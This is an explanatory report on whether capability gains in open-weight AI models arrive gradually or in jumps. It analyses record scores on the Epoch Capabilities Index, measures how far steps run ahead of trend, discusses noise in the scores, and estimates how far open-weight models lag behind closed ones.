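# Whether capability gains from open-weight AI models come gradually or abruptly

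## What would count as gradual or abrupt progress?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds to a user. Examples include Meta's Llama series, Alibaba's Qwen series and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's app or programming interface.

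"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source in science and software means that outsiders get the code, the data and the methods, and that the Open Source Initiative has published a similar definition for AI. Many AI releases called "open" leave out the training data or the full code, so users can run the model and train it further but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This matters less for capability and risk than it may seem, because the weights hold the result of the expensive part of the work.

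Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can patch it, block a user or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Users can cheaply remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new data, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's models were allegedly used in Chinese military work that the licence explicitly prohibited. The permanence of a release is the main reason the pace of open-weight progress matters. If each model is only a little better than the last, people can prepare for the next one, but if a model is unexpectedly much better, nobody can withdraw it.

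### Why the frontier is always a staircase

The open-weight frontier is the best score any open-weight model has reached by a given date. It cannot fall, and it rises only when somebody releases a better model, so its graph stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps. The graph would have these jumps even if developers' know-how improved by the same amount every day.

Other technologies show the same pattern when examined closely. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million product records to track 29 capabilities of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They defined a substantial advance as a rise of more than about 26% in the capability of the best products on sale, and found that 77.8% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year.

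The size and frequency of capability jumps depend partly on release schedules. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score for open-weight and closed models. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, and the individual jumps were smaller. A company that publishes three interim versions produces three small jumps, while a more secretive company produces one large jump to the same level. Jumps are therefore evidence of abrupt progress only if they are large relative to the trend.

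### Four meanings of "abrupt"

People who call progress abrupt may have any of four claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

Progress could be called abrupt if a single model made an unusually large step. Showing this requires a well-established earlier trend and a new record outside the range a careful forecaster would have predicted from it. Epoch AI publishes such a range for the overall frontier, which includes closed models. Using data from 1 September 2026, it put the trend for 1 October at 166.4 ECI points, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record model of 163.0 to 172.1. A model scoring 170 on that date would have been above the trend but within the expected range.

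A lasting change in the rate of progress does not require a large step. The evidence for one has to come from a run of later records that fit a steeper line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well each one predicted later models. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning line started higher and climbed two to three times as fast, so a step and a change of rate happened together. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts at working code, a single straight line fitted best.

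It is easy to claim acceleration too early. A burst of releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with interpolated daily values. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested its acceleration detector on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and the detector falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

A particular skill can also appear suddenly while average scores rise smoothly, because a jump in one skill barely affects an average over dozens of benchmarks. Evidence of such a jump would be scores on that skill that stay near zero for several successive models and then become high, together with a check that the scoring rule did not hide partial progress.

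Finally, the claim may be about risk. Benchmark results alone cannot establish such a claim, because the harm that a release adds depends on what people could already do with existing tools and models. The best evidence would compare people working with the new model to people working without it. A small gain in capability could in principle let users cross a dangerous threshold, while a large gain could add little risk if equally useful tools were already available. Özcan and colleagues warn that without advance testing, society may discover such a threshold only after release.

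### Measuring a step against the trend

For large steps there is a simple measure. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, developed it to find out how often technologies in general have leapt ahead of their own trends. As set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it is:

discontinuity (in years) = step size ÷ previous yearly rate − years since the last record

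In an invented example, the open-weight frontier on some index rises from 100 to 110 points over one year, with the 110-point record set on the last day. Six months later, a new model scores 118. At 10 points a year, the 8-point step is 0.8 years of progress. Subtracting the half year that has passed gives a discontinuity of 0.3 years, or a little under four months. If the same model had come out a full year after the previous record, the result would be −0.2 years, meaning the model was behind the trend. Because this measure subtracts the waiting time, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of expected progress in one step does not count as a discontinuity.

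This measure's weakness is that the analyst has to choose the "previous yearly rate". If the frontier had risen by only 5 points a year over a longer period and the analyst used that rate, the same 8 points would equal 1.6 years of progress, and the discontinuity would be 1.1 years, nearly four times as large. AI Impacts judged by eye where a trend began and whether it was linear or exponential, and it accepted a faster rate as the new trend only after two fast records in a row. It reserved the word "robust" for clear departures from an orderly trend, since a point that misses a noisy trend is not very surprising.

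AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) classed ten years' worth of progress arriving at once as a "substantial" discontinuity and a hundred years' worth as a "large" one. Of 38 historical trends, 20 contained at least one substantial discontinuity and 15 at least one large one. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

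These frequencies are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Of the trends in a single product feature, such as the size of ships, 13 of 16 had a substantial discontinuity, compared with 2 of 6 trends closer to a product's overall performance. A broad capability index resembles the second group more, though six cases is a small sample. The study's two AI series, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image-recognition errors around the 2012 breakthrough of the AlexNet neural network, had no jump of ten years or more, but the image-recognition comparison used only two years of earlier data.

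AI Impacts' thresholds are of little direct use for open-weight models. The current ECI series begins in 2023, so for a ten-year discontinuity, one model would have to add more than twice the total gain from open-weight models since then. It makes more sense to measure jumps in months, and a jump one year ahead of trend would be very large.

### How a capability index works

Measuring steps over several years requires a score that can distinguish models throughout that period. New models soon get nearly everything right on a single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), so it can no longer distinguish them. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch AI index combines 41.

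The underlying idea comes from educational testing. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability C minus the task's difficulty D:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The slope a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, two units to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

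Ho and colleagues, whose method the ECI uses, apply the formula to a model's average score on each benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They then use a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models don't all need to be tested on every benchmark, because those tested on both an easy one and a hard one show how the two compare in difficulty. The index can therefore compare an old model and a new one that have no benchmark in common.

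The units are partly a convention. Only the difference C − D enters the formula, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also changes no prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher, but that does not mean it is 15% more capable. The choice of scale does not affect the discontinuity measure, because the step and the yearly rate are in the same units and the units cancel.

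The choice of curve is a bigger problem. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the assumed curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two, and that no independent fact about AI ability confirms this. A different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, and these changes would not cancel out of a discontinuity calculation. But the essay grants that the broad picture would stay the same, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. The long-run trend is therefore more reliable than a comparison between two steps of similar size.

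New results can also shift the scores of models that nobody has tested again, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. In the data Epoch AI published in May, two Chinese models from April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 149.94 and 151.60, a difference of about 1.7 points. By September their scores were 150.85 and 151.00, a difference of 0.15. The 90% confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 alone ran from 149.4 to 152.6. Steps of a point or two are probably best treated as noise.

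The index may also overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to popular benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do.

### Lag, score gap and the sources of improvement

The gap between open-weight and closed models can be measured in time or in points. Suppose the closed frontier climbs steadily by 12 points a year, from 120 one January to 132 the next, and the open-weight frontier follows the same line six months later. In the second January, the open-weight frontier is at 126, a score the closed frontier passed the previous July, so it trails by 6 points and six months. If both frontiers instead climbed 24 points a year with the same delay, the score gap would double to 12 points, but the lag would still be six months. A widening gap in points therefore does not by itself mean that open-weight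 developers are falling further behind in time.

In practice, frontiers advance in steps, so the lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight record and then drops. Epoch AI therefore averages the lag over every day in a period. The average depends on what counts as one model matching another. For January to May 2026, it was four months if a statistical tie counted as a match and six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

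One source of the gains is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. Ho and colleagues find that index scores rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a method needs to reach a given capability. If a new method needs half as much, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a base year. For example, using three times as many operations at twice the efficiency increases effective compute sixfold.

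Post-training is all the training a model gets after its initial training on a large body of text. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Heavier use of reinforcement learning coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate of algorithmic progress because a distilled model's compute total does not include the compute used to train the stronger model.

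## How often do record-setting open-weight models appear, and how large are the steps?

Between February 2023 and July 2026, 24 models in turn held the highest open-weight score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A new record came every 54 days on average. The median step was 2.0 points, which is about seven weeks of progress at the long-run rate. Two steps were much larger. DeepSeek-R1 added 6.6 points in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 added 5.3 in July 2026.

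The table lists all 24 records. The scores all come from one snapshot of Epoch AI's data, published in September 2026, to avoid mixing different fits of the index. The last column shows the discontinuity measure in months instead of years, calculated at a rate of 14 points a year. A positive number means the model arrived ahead of the trend.

| Model | Developer | Date | ECI | 90% interval | Step | Days since last record | Months ahead of trend |
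|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Meta | 24 Feb 2023 | 109.71 | 101.7–114.1 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | 18 Jul 2023 | 113.57 | 106.0–117.5 | 3.86 | 144 | −1.4 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | Stability AI | 20 Jul 2023 | 116.79 | 110.1–120.2 | 3.22 | 2 | +2.7 |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | 2 Nov 2023 | 117.04 | 109.8–120.1 | 0.25 | 105 | −3.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | 11 Dec 2023 | 118.04 | 110.8–120.7 | 1.00 | 39 | −0.4 |
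| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral | 17 Apr 2024 | 121.22 | 114.4–123.5 | 3.18 | 128 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | 18 Apr 2024 | 122.56 | 117.3–125.6 | 1.34 | 1 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 124.59 | 119.0–127.1 | 2.03 | 19 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 7 Jun 2024 | 125.34 | 119.7–126.8 | 0.75 | 31 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 23 Jul 2024 | 128.97 | 124.7–130.8 | 3.63 | 46 | +1.6 |
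| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 19 Sep 2024 | 129.07 | 122.9–130.7 | 0.10 | 58 | −1.8 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 12 Dec 2024 | 131.04 | 125.3–132.4 | 1.97 | 84 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 Dec 2024 | 133.12 | 128.6–135.6 | 2.08 | 14 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.72 | 137.3–140.8 | 6.60 | 25 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 141.97 | 140.0–143.4 | 2.25 | 128 | −2.3 |
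| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 25 Jul 2025 | 144.77 | 142.7–147.6 | 2.80 | 58 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | 29 Sep 2025 | 144.99 | 142.5–146.8 | 0.22 | 66 | −2.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.11 | 143.6–147.5 | 1.12 | 38 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.47 | 144.8–147.7 | 0.36 | 25 | −0.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.22 | 146.7–149.4 | 1.75 | 57 | −0.4 |
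| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 Apr 2026 | 150.85 | 149.3–152.0 | 2.63 | 70 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.00 | 149.4–152.6 | 0.15 | 13 | −0.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 Jun 2026 | 152.02 | 150.2–154.0 | 1.02 | 57 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.33 | 154.7–159.7 | 5.31 | 30 | +3.6 |

The date for Kimi K3 is the day Moonshot announced it. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* dates the release of the weights to 27 July. Using that date instead would lengthen the wait to 41 days and lower the last figure to 3.2 months.

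### Measuring the steps against the trend

The rate of 14 points a year does not depend much on the start and end dates, provided they are far apart. From Llama 2-70B in July 2023 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the open-weight frontier rose 37.4 points in 2.76 years, or 13.6 a year. The same calculation with the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 gives just under 14, and the whole table, from LLaMA-65B to Kimi K3, gives just over 14.

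DeepSeek-R1's 6.60-point step equals 5.7 months of progress at the trend rate of 14 points a year. The previous record was 25 days old, so about 0.8 months of that progress was expected, which puts the model 4.8 months ahead of the trend. Fifteen of the 23 steps are on or behind the trend, and six of the other eight are less than three months ahead of it.

The measure should be calculated with the rate of progress before each step, but the table uses one rate for the whole period. Using the earlier rate makes little difference to R1. The frontier had risen 12.7 points a year before R1, which puts R1 5.4 months ahead. The difference is larger for Kimi K3, because the frontier rose only 8.8 points a year between R1 and GLM-5.2, which puts K3 6.3 months ahead. Both models therefore count as clear jumps, but of about half a year at most, far below AI Impacts' thresholds.

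The rate of progress also varied between periods. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to the R1 update in May 2025, the frontier gained 8.9 points in five months, a rate of 21 points a year. From Qwen3-235B Thinking in July 2025 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it gained 6.2 points in nine months, or 8.5 a year. This does not establish that open-weight progress sped up and then slowed down, because a steady trend with an occasional large step could produce similar rates, depending on whether each period includes a step. R1 alone accounted for three-quarters of the gain in the first period, and Kimi K3 made up most of the shortfall three months after the second period ended. Measured from July 2025 to K3, the rate is 12.9 points a year.

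The open-weight frontier also shows no sign of having become permanently steeper when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the rate of improvement for the best model of any kind nearly doubled in April 2024. Excluding R1's own step, the open-weight frontier rose 13.5 points a year from Llama 2-70B to DeepSeek-V3 and 11.9 points a year from R1 to Kimi K3. Open-weight models were probably improving unusually fast before R1 because they had started so far below GPT-4.

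### Was Kimi K3 a surprise?

According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. But Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, as thezvi observed in *On Kimi K3*.

Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks, and that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which the model takes many actions in a row), and none seriously tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Moonshot acknowledged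 in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, that K3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

From the first available results, scaling01 estimated K3's ECI at 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI's later figure of 157.3 is within that interval, but at 155.5, K3 would have added only 3.5 points and been two months ahead of the trend instead of 3.6 months. scaling01 had expected no break in the trend because K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a bit less than twice the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and neither of the two possible trend breaks of the past five years had come from model size.

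### How much of the staircase is noise?

Most of the steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI estimates that uncertainty by drawing benchmark results at random from its full dataset, with repeats allowed, and refitting the index to each sample. A score that depends heavily on a few results varies a lot between samples. In the table, the median interval is 6.6 points wide, more than three times the median step. Only R1 and Kimi K3 have intervals that do not overlap the previous record holder's.

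Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ in capability. Their errors are partly shared, because dropping a benchmark can move both scores in the same direction, so the difference between the models can be more certain than either score alone. Epoch AI therefore compares pairs of models within each sample. Still, when models are separated by small steps, their order can change between versions of the data. In the May data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored below Qwen3-235B Thinking, so neither set a record, and the record did not rise for 129 days. In the September data, both models set records, and an earlier Qwen3 model, from April 2025, fell 0.08 points short of one.

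The widths of the intervals also changed. The interval for Kimi K2.6 was 10.8 points wide in May and 3.2 in September. The May intervals were wide enough that even those for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 overlapped slightly.

Two further problems affect the sizes of the steps. The record holder is the model with the highest estimated score, and when many models have similar ability, the highest estimate is likely to be partly due to luck, so some apparent records reflect no real improvement. Missing models hide real records, which merges two steps into one. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model, in November 2024, two months before R1, but it has no ECI score in the May data. If it was already better than DeepSeek-V3, R1's true step was smaller than 6.6 points.

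The data can therefore support the claim that there were two steps of more than five points in 41 months. They are much weaker evidence about medium-sized steps, because a model that was really three points better than its predecessor, equal to about two and a half months of progress, could easily look like an ordinary entry in the table.

### How many releases set a record?

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counted 324 open-weight models up to 17 June 2026, of which 23, or about one in 14, had scored higher than every open-weight model before them. The scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The count applies the current version of the index to old models, so the 2023 scores are very low and their order is unreliable. yaroslavvb removed one small model by hand because stronger open models already existed when it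 came out. Many of the 324 are small models that were not built to set records, so flagship models must set them at a much higher rate.

The ECI table also has 23 records up to that date, but the two lists differ. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, set a record on the Intelligence Index but scored 149.2 on the ECI, nearly two points below Kimi K2.6.

V4-Pro was one of several strong Chinese models released that month. GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April, Kimi K2.6 on 20 April and V4-Pro on 24 April. At the end of the month, Artificial Analysis (2026) described K2.6, V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro as comparable to leading proprietary models at between half and one-sixth of the price. The April releases gave users several good options at once, but together they raised the ECI frontier by only 2.8 points, 2.6 of which came from GLM-5.1. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes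 Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* reported that K2.6 led GLM-5.1 by three points on the Intelligence Index, compared with 0.15 on the ECI, so the division of April's gain between the two models is less certain than the total.

Kimi K3 seems to have kept the record through August. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model five ECI points behind the closed leader on 1 September, and K3 is also five points behind Claude Fable 5 in the table's data.

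For the rest of 2026, the best comparison uses a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which estimates general capability with the same family of statistical models as the ECI (Artificial Analysis, *AI Trends*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives two scores from late in the year. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November, led all open-weight models in early December with 337 points. Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December with 323. It was the best American open-weight model but set no overall record. Chinese companies have set every record in the ECI table since DeepSeek-V3.

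These points are not ECI points, but the dates in Raschka's comparison allow a rough conversion. When its weights came out, K3 matched a level that closed models had reached 95 days earlier, on 23 April. K3.1 Pro matched a level they had reached on 1 September. Moonshot took 100 days to go from K3 to K3.1 Pro, a gain that took closed models 131 days. That puts K3.1 Pro about one month ahead of schedule, a much smaller step than K3. If another company's model held the record for part of the autumn, the step at K3.1 Pro's release was even smaller.

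### Do more frequent releases mean smaller steps?

If capability rose smoothly and each release only reflected its level at the time, records set after longer gaps would be larger improvements. This pattern fits The Decoder's account of the overall frontier but not the open-weight table.

Longer waits between records did not bring larger steps on average. Nine of the 23 steps came within 31 days of the previous record and averaged 2.4 points, while the other 14 averaged 1.8. The two largest steps both followed waits of 30 days or less, while Yi-34B added a quarter of a point after 105 days. The average step was also similar in busier and quieter years. The eight records in 2024 averaged 1.9 points, the six in 2025 averaged 2.2, and the five in 2026, up to Kimi K3, also averaged 2.2.

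There are too few steps and too much noise for the difference between 2.4 and 1.8 points to mean anything. But the expected pattern should have been strong enough to show. A good explanation for its absence is that the wait since the last record measures the time since *any* company released a leading model, and the new model's developer may have been working for much longer. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 30 days after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 but 87 days after Moonshot's own previous record, Kimi K2.6.

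Looking at Moonshot alone removes that problem. Its main releases from July 2025 to July 2026 scored 140.6, 146.1, 148.2, 151.0 and 157.3. The last three each came 82 to 87 days after the previous release, but the gains were 2.1, 2.8 and 6.3 points. Some of that variation may again be measurement error.

The size of the steps also depends on the order of releases. On 31 July, 15 days after Moonshot announced K3, DeepSeek released an update of its open-weight V4 Flash model that scored 154.4, which was not a record. If the update had come out just before K3, it would have accounted for 2.3 of K3's 5.3 points. The table would then contain two moderately large steps instead of one very large one, although the same two models would have been out by the end of July.

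Frequent releases do not limit how large the next step in capability can be. Its size depends on how much progress the next company to release has made since its own last model, which outsiders cannot see in advance.

### The punctuated-progress model

Openness may be linked to the pace of records. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studies how records are broken in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures and Formula 1 racing. Its data cover 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks.

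They found the same three patterns everywhere. Most attempts fell within a few very long periods without a record. The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than the logarithm of that number. Records also came in bursts: the longer a field had gone without one, the longer the next one was likely to take.

Their explanation treats a solution as a bundle of components, each with a score between 0 and 1. The solution's performance is the weighted sum of these scores:

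performance = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each new attempt is either radical or incremental. A radical attempt draws new random scores for all the components. An incremental attempt starts from the best existing solution and redraws the score of a single component. Once a redraw beats the old score, the search moves on to the next component.

Incremental attempts produce the bursts. If a component scores 0.5, a random redraw improves it half the time. At 0.95, only one redraw in 20 does. While there are still mediocre components to work on, improvements follow one another quickly. After the easy gains are gone, records become rare until a lucky redraw or a radical attempt succeeds. After n attempts, of which a share p are incremental, the expected number of records grows roughly as

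p × n/ln n + (1 − p) × ln n

For large n the first term is much bigger, so nearly all records come from incremental work.

The logarithm in the second term is what chance alone would give. If all attempts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the nth attempt has a one-in-n chance of being the best so far, and these chances add up to 6.4 expected records over 324 attempts. The 324 open-weight models include 23 records, well above that number. This rules out chance alone as the explanation, but it does not confirm the model behind the formula, since any steady improvement in methods or budgets would also raise the count.

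An incremental attempt needs an existing solution to start from, so it matters whether the current best one is public. Everyone can refine a public solution, but if the leader keeps it secret, everyone else has to refine something worse or attempt a large leap past a solution they cannot see. Yin and Wang derive two predictions from this and test both.

Yin and Wang studied the effect of disclosure using 19 programming contests on problems that are very hard to solve exactly. In the early contests, participants could see each other's solutions throughout. Later contests hid all solutions for the first two days. Yin and Wang compared these hidden phases with the same period in the fully open contests, and with the open phases that followed. Open phases had about 2.3 times as many records over equal intervals. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't come from a randomised experiment. The organisers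 changed the format at a certain point, and the contests before and after may have differed in other ways. Within a single contest, the open phase always came later, so some of its records may have come from participants suddenly being able to combine two days of hidden work.

The model also predicts that when solutions stay secret, the leader's chance of setting another record on the nth attempt falls in proportion to 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls in proportion to 1/n. Between the hundredth and the ten-thousandth attempt, the leader's chance would halve, while a rival's would drop to a hundredth of what it was. Data-science competitions showed this kind of divergence.

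### Does the model apply to open-weight AI?

Yin and Wang expect developers who release code or weights to accumulate advances faster, through many small refinements, while developers who cannot build on closed frontier models depend on rarer leaps. If that is right, open-weight progress should consist of frequent, small steps. However, their contest result concerns the number of records, not their size, so it does not show that capability rose 2.3 times as fast in the open phases.

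In the ECI table, the record passed to a different company in 19 of 23 cases, and no company has set two records in a row since July 2025. Holding the open-weight record seems to bring little advantage, as one would expect if rivals can study the leading model. One would expect the same from several companies with similar talent and budgets, whether or not they learned from each other.

Other features fit badly. The longest wait in the table is 144 days, less than three times the average, so the table shows nothing like the long stagnation in Yin and Wang's data. Records also do not clearly lead to more records, since the four waits of more than 100 days were followed by waits of 2, 39, 1 and 58 days. However, Yin and Wang count attempts instead of days, and 23 waits are too few to settle whether the pattern fits.

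The biggest difference is how much work an attempt takes. A contestant can copy the leading program, change one line and submit it within minutes. Stability AI did something close to this in July 2023, when it fine-tuned Llama 2-70B to make Stable Beluga 2, which beat Llama 2-70B on the ECI within two days of that model's release. Stable Beluga 2 appears to be the only model in the table that set a record by refining another company's weights. The others came from developers who trained their own models, often using published methods, and each new flagship required a large training run. Training a better model is still expensive, even though published weights make existing models cheap to adapt. The factor of 2.3 therefore can't be applied to AI developers, even if the effect is in the same direction.

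Open-weight developers are also in both of Yin and Wang's situations at once. They can inspect each other's models in full, but they can see only the outputs of the best models, which are closed. The theory would then predict small steps among the open-weight companies, with an occasional leap when one works out something the closed developers already know. R1 is a plausible example of such a leap. It came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models and made the largest step in the table.

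## Does the lag behind closed models stay steady?

DeepSeek-R1 was a leap only in comparison with other open-weight models. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models. It scored 6.6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than the previous closed leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 raised the open-weight record by the same amount 130 days later.

If open-weight models always trailed closed ones by the same amount of time, the open-weight frontier would repeat every jump and change of speed in the closed frontier, and anyone watching closed models would get several months' warning.

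Open-weight models have not followed the progress of closed models exactly. Epoch AI finds that the best models of any kind have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained only 6. The pace of improvement among the best open-weight models has not changed in the same way.

Kimi K3's jump in July 2026 also had no closed counterpart. From Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the closed frontier rose from 153.5 to 159.4 in steps of less than two points. K3 covered most of that distance at once. The day before its launch, no open-weight model had outscored Gemini 3 Pro, which was then eight months old. K3 scored close to GPT-5.4 Pro, which was a little over four months old. (These closed scores come from Epoch AI's May data and the open-weight ones from September, so the comparison is approximate.)

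Open-weight models can jump in capability because closed models jumped earlier or because the lag suddenly shrank. A shorter lag can add no more points than the score gap between open-weight and closed models, unless the new model overtakes every closed one. In early 2026 that gap averaged 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI's estimate from May 2026 covers every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, its researchers did the following:

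1. They took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. They compared it with past holders of the overall record, using bootstrap samples, the randomly redrawn versions of the data that also give the ECI its confidence intervals.
3. They treated the open-weight model as having caught up with a past record holder if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.
4. They found the most recent date on which it had caught up with the record holder of the time. The lag is the number of days since that date.

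If the open-weight model wins 60 of 1,000 samples, it counts as having caught up even though it lost the other 940, but it would not with 40 wins.

The 5% rule gives the average lag of four months, compared with six if the open-weight model's main score must be strictly higher. For example, Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model on 28 May, with 151.6 points to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. Under the strict rule, it had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which was 191 days old, so the lag was at least 191 days. Under the 5% rule, K2.6 would count as level if it scored higher in just one sample in 20, and the lag would then be measured from a later closed release.

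The 5% rule favors open-weight models, especially when scores are noisy. The average score gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) supports the longer estimate, since it equals seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month estimate than to the four-month one. The interval for K2.6 was much narrower in September's data than in May's, so applying the same rule to the newer scores would probably give a longer lag for the same period.

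Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), with a score gap of 7 points (0 to 14). That estimate averaged the lag over score levels instead of days. Some strong open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also had no score yet, which may have made the most recent gap look too large. The newer estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval, so the two estimates do not establish that the lag grew.

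The lag also varied widely around its three-month average. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, under a rule that counted its score of 125 as level with GPT-4's 126. In July, Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model in the world, and the measured lag disappeared until o1-mini came out in September. Much of this swing occurred because GPT-4 had stayed near the top for about a year, so moving from just below its score to slightly above it cut the measured lag from many months to almost none.

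### The lag on release day

Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag on the day its weights became public, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The table's last column names closed models released on the matching dates.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | Closed models had reached that level by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 (GPT-4o) |
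| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 days | 12 Sep 2024 (o1-preview and o1-mini) |
| Kimi K3 | 27 Jul 2026 | 95 days | 23 Apr 2026 (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 Nov 2026 | 64 days | 1 Sep 2026 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 Dec 2026 | 175 days | 9 Jun 2026 (Claude Fable 5) |

Without Ergo, which set no open-weight record, the average is 90 days.

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days had become 93, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

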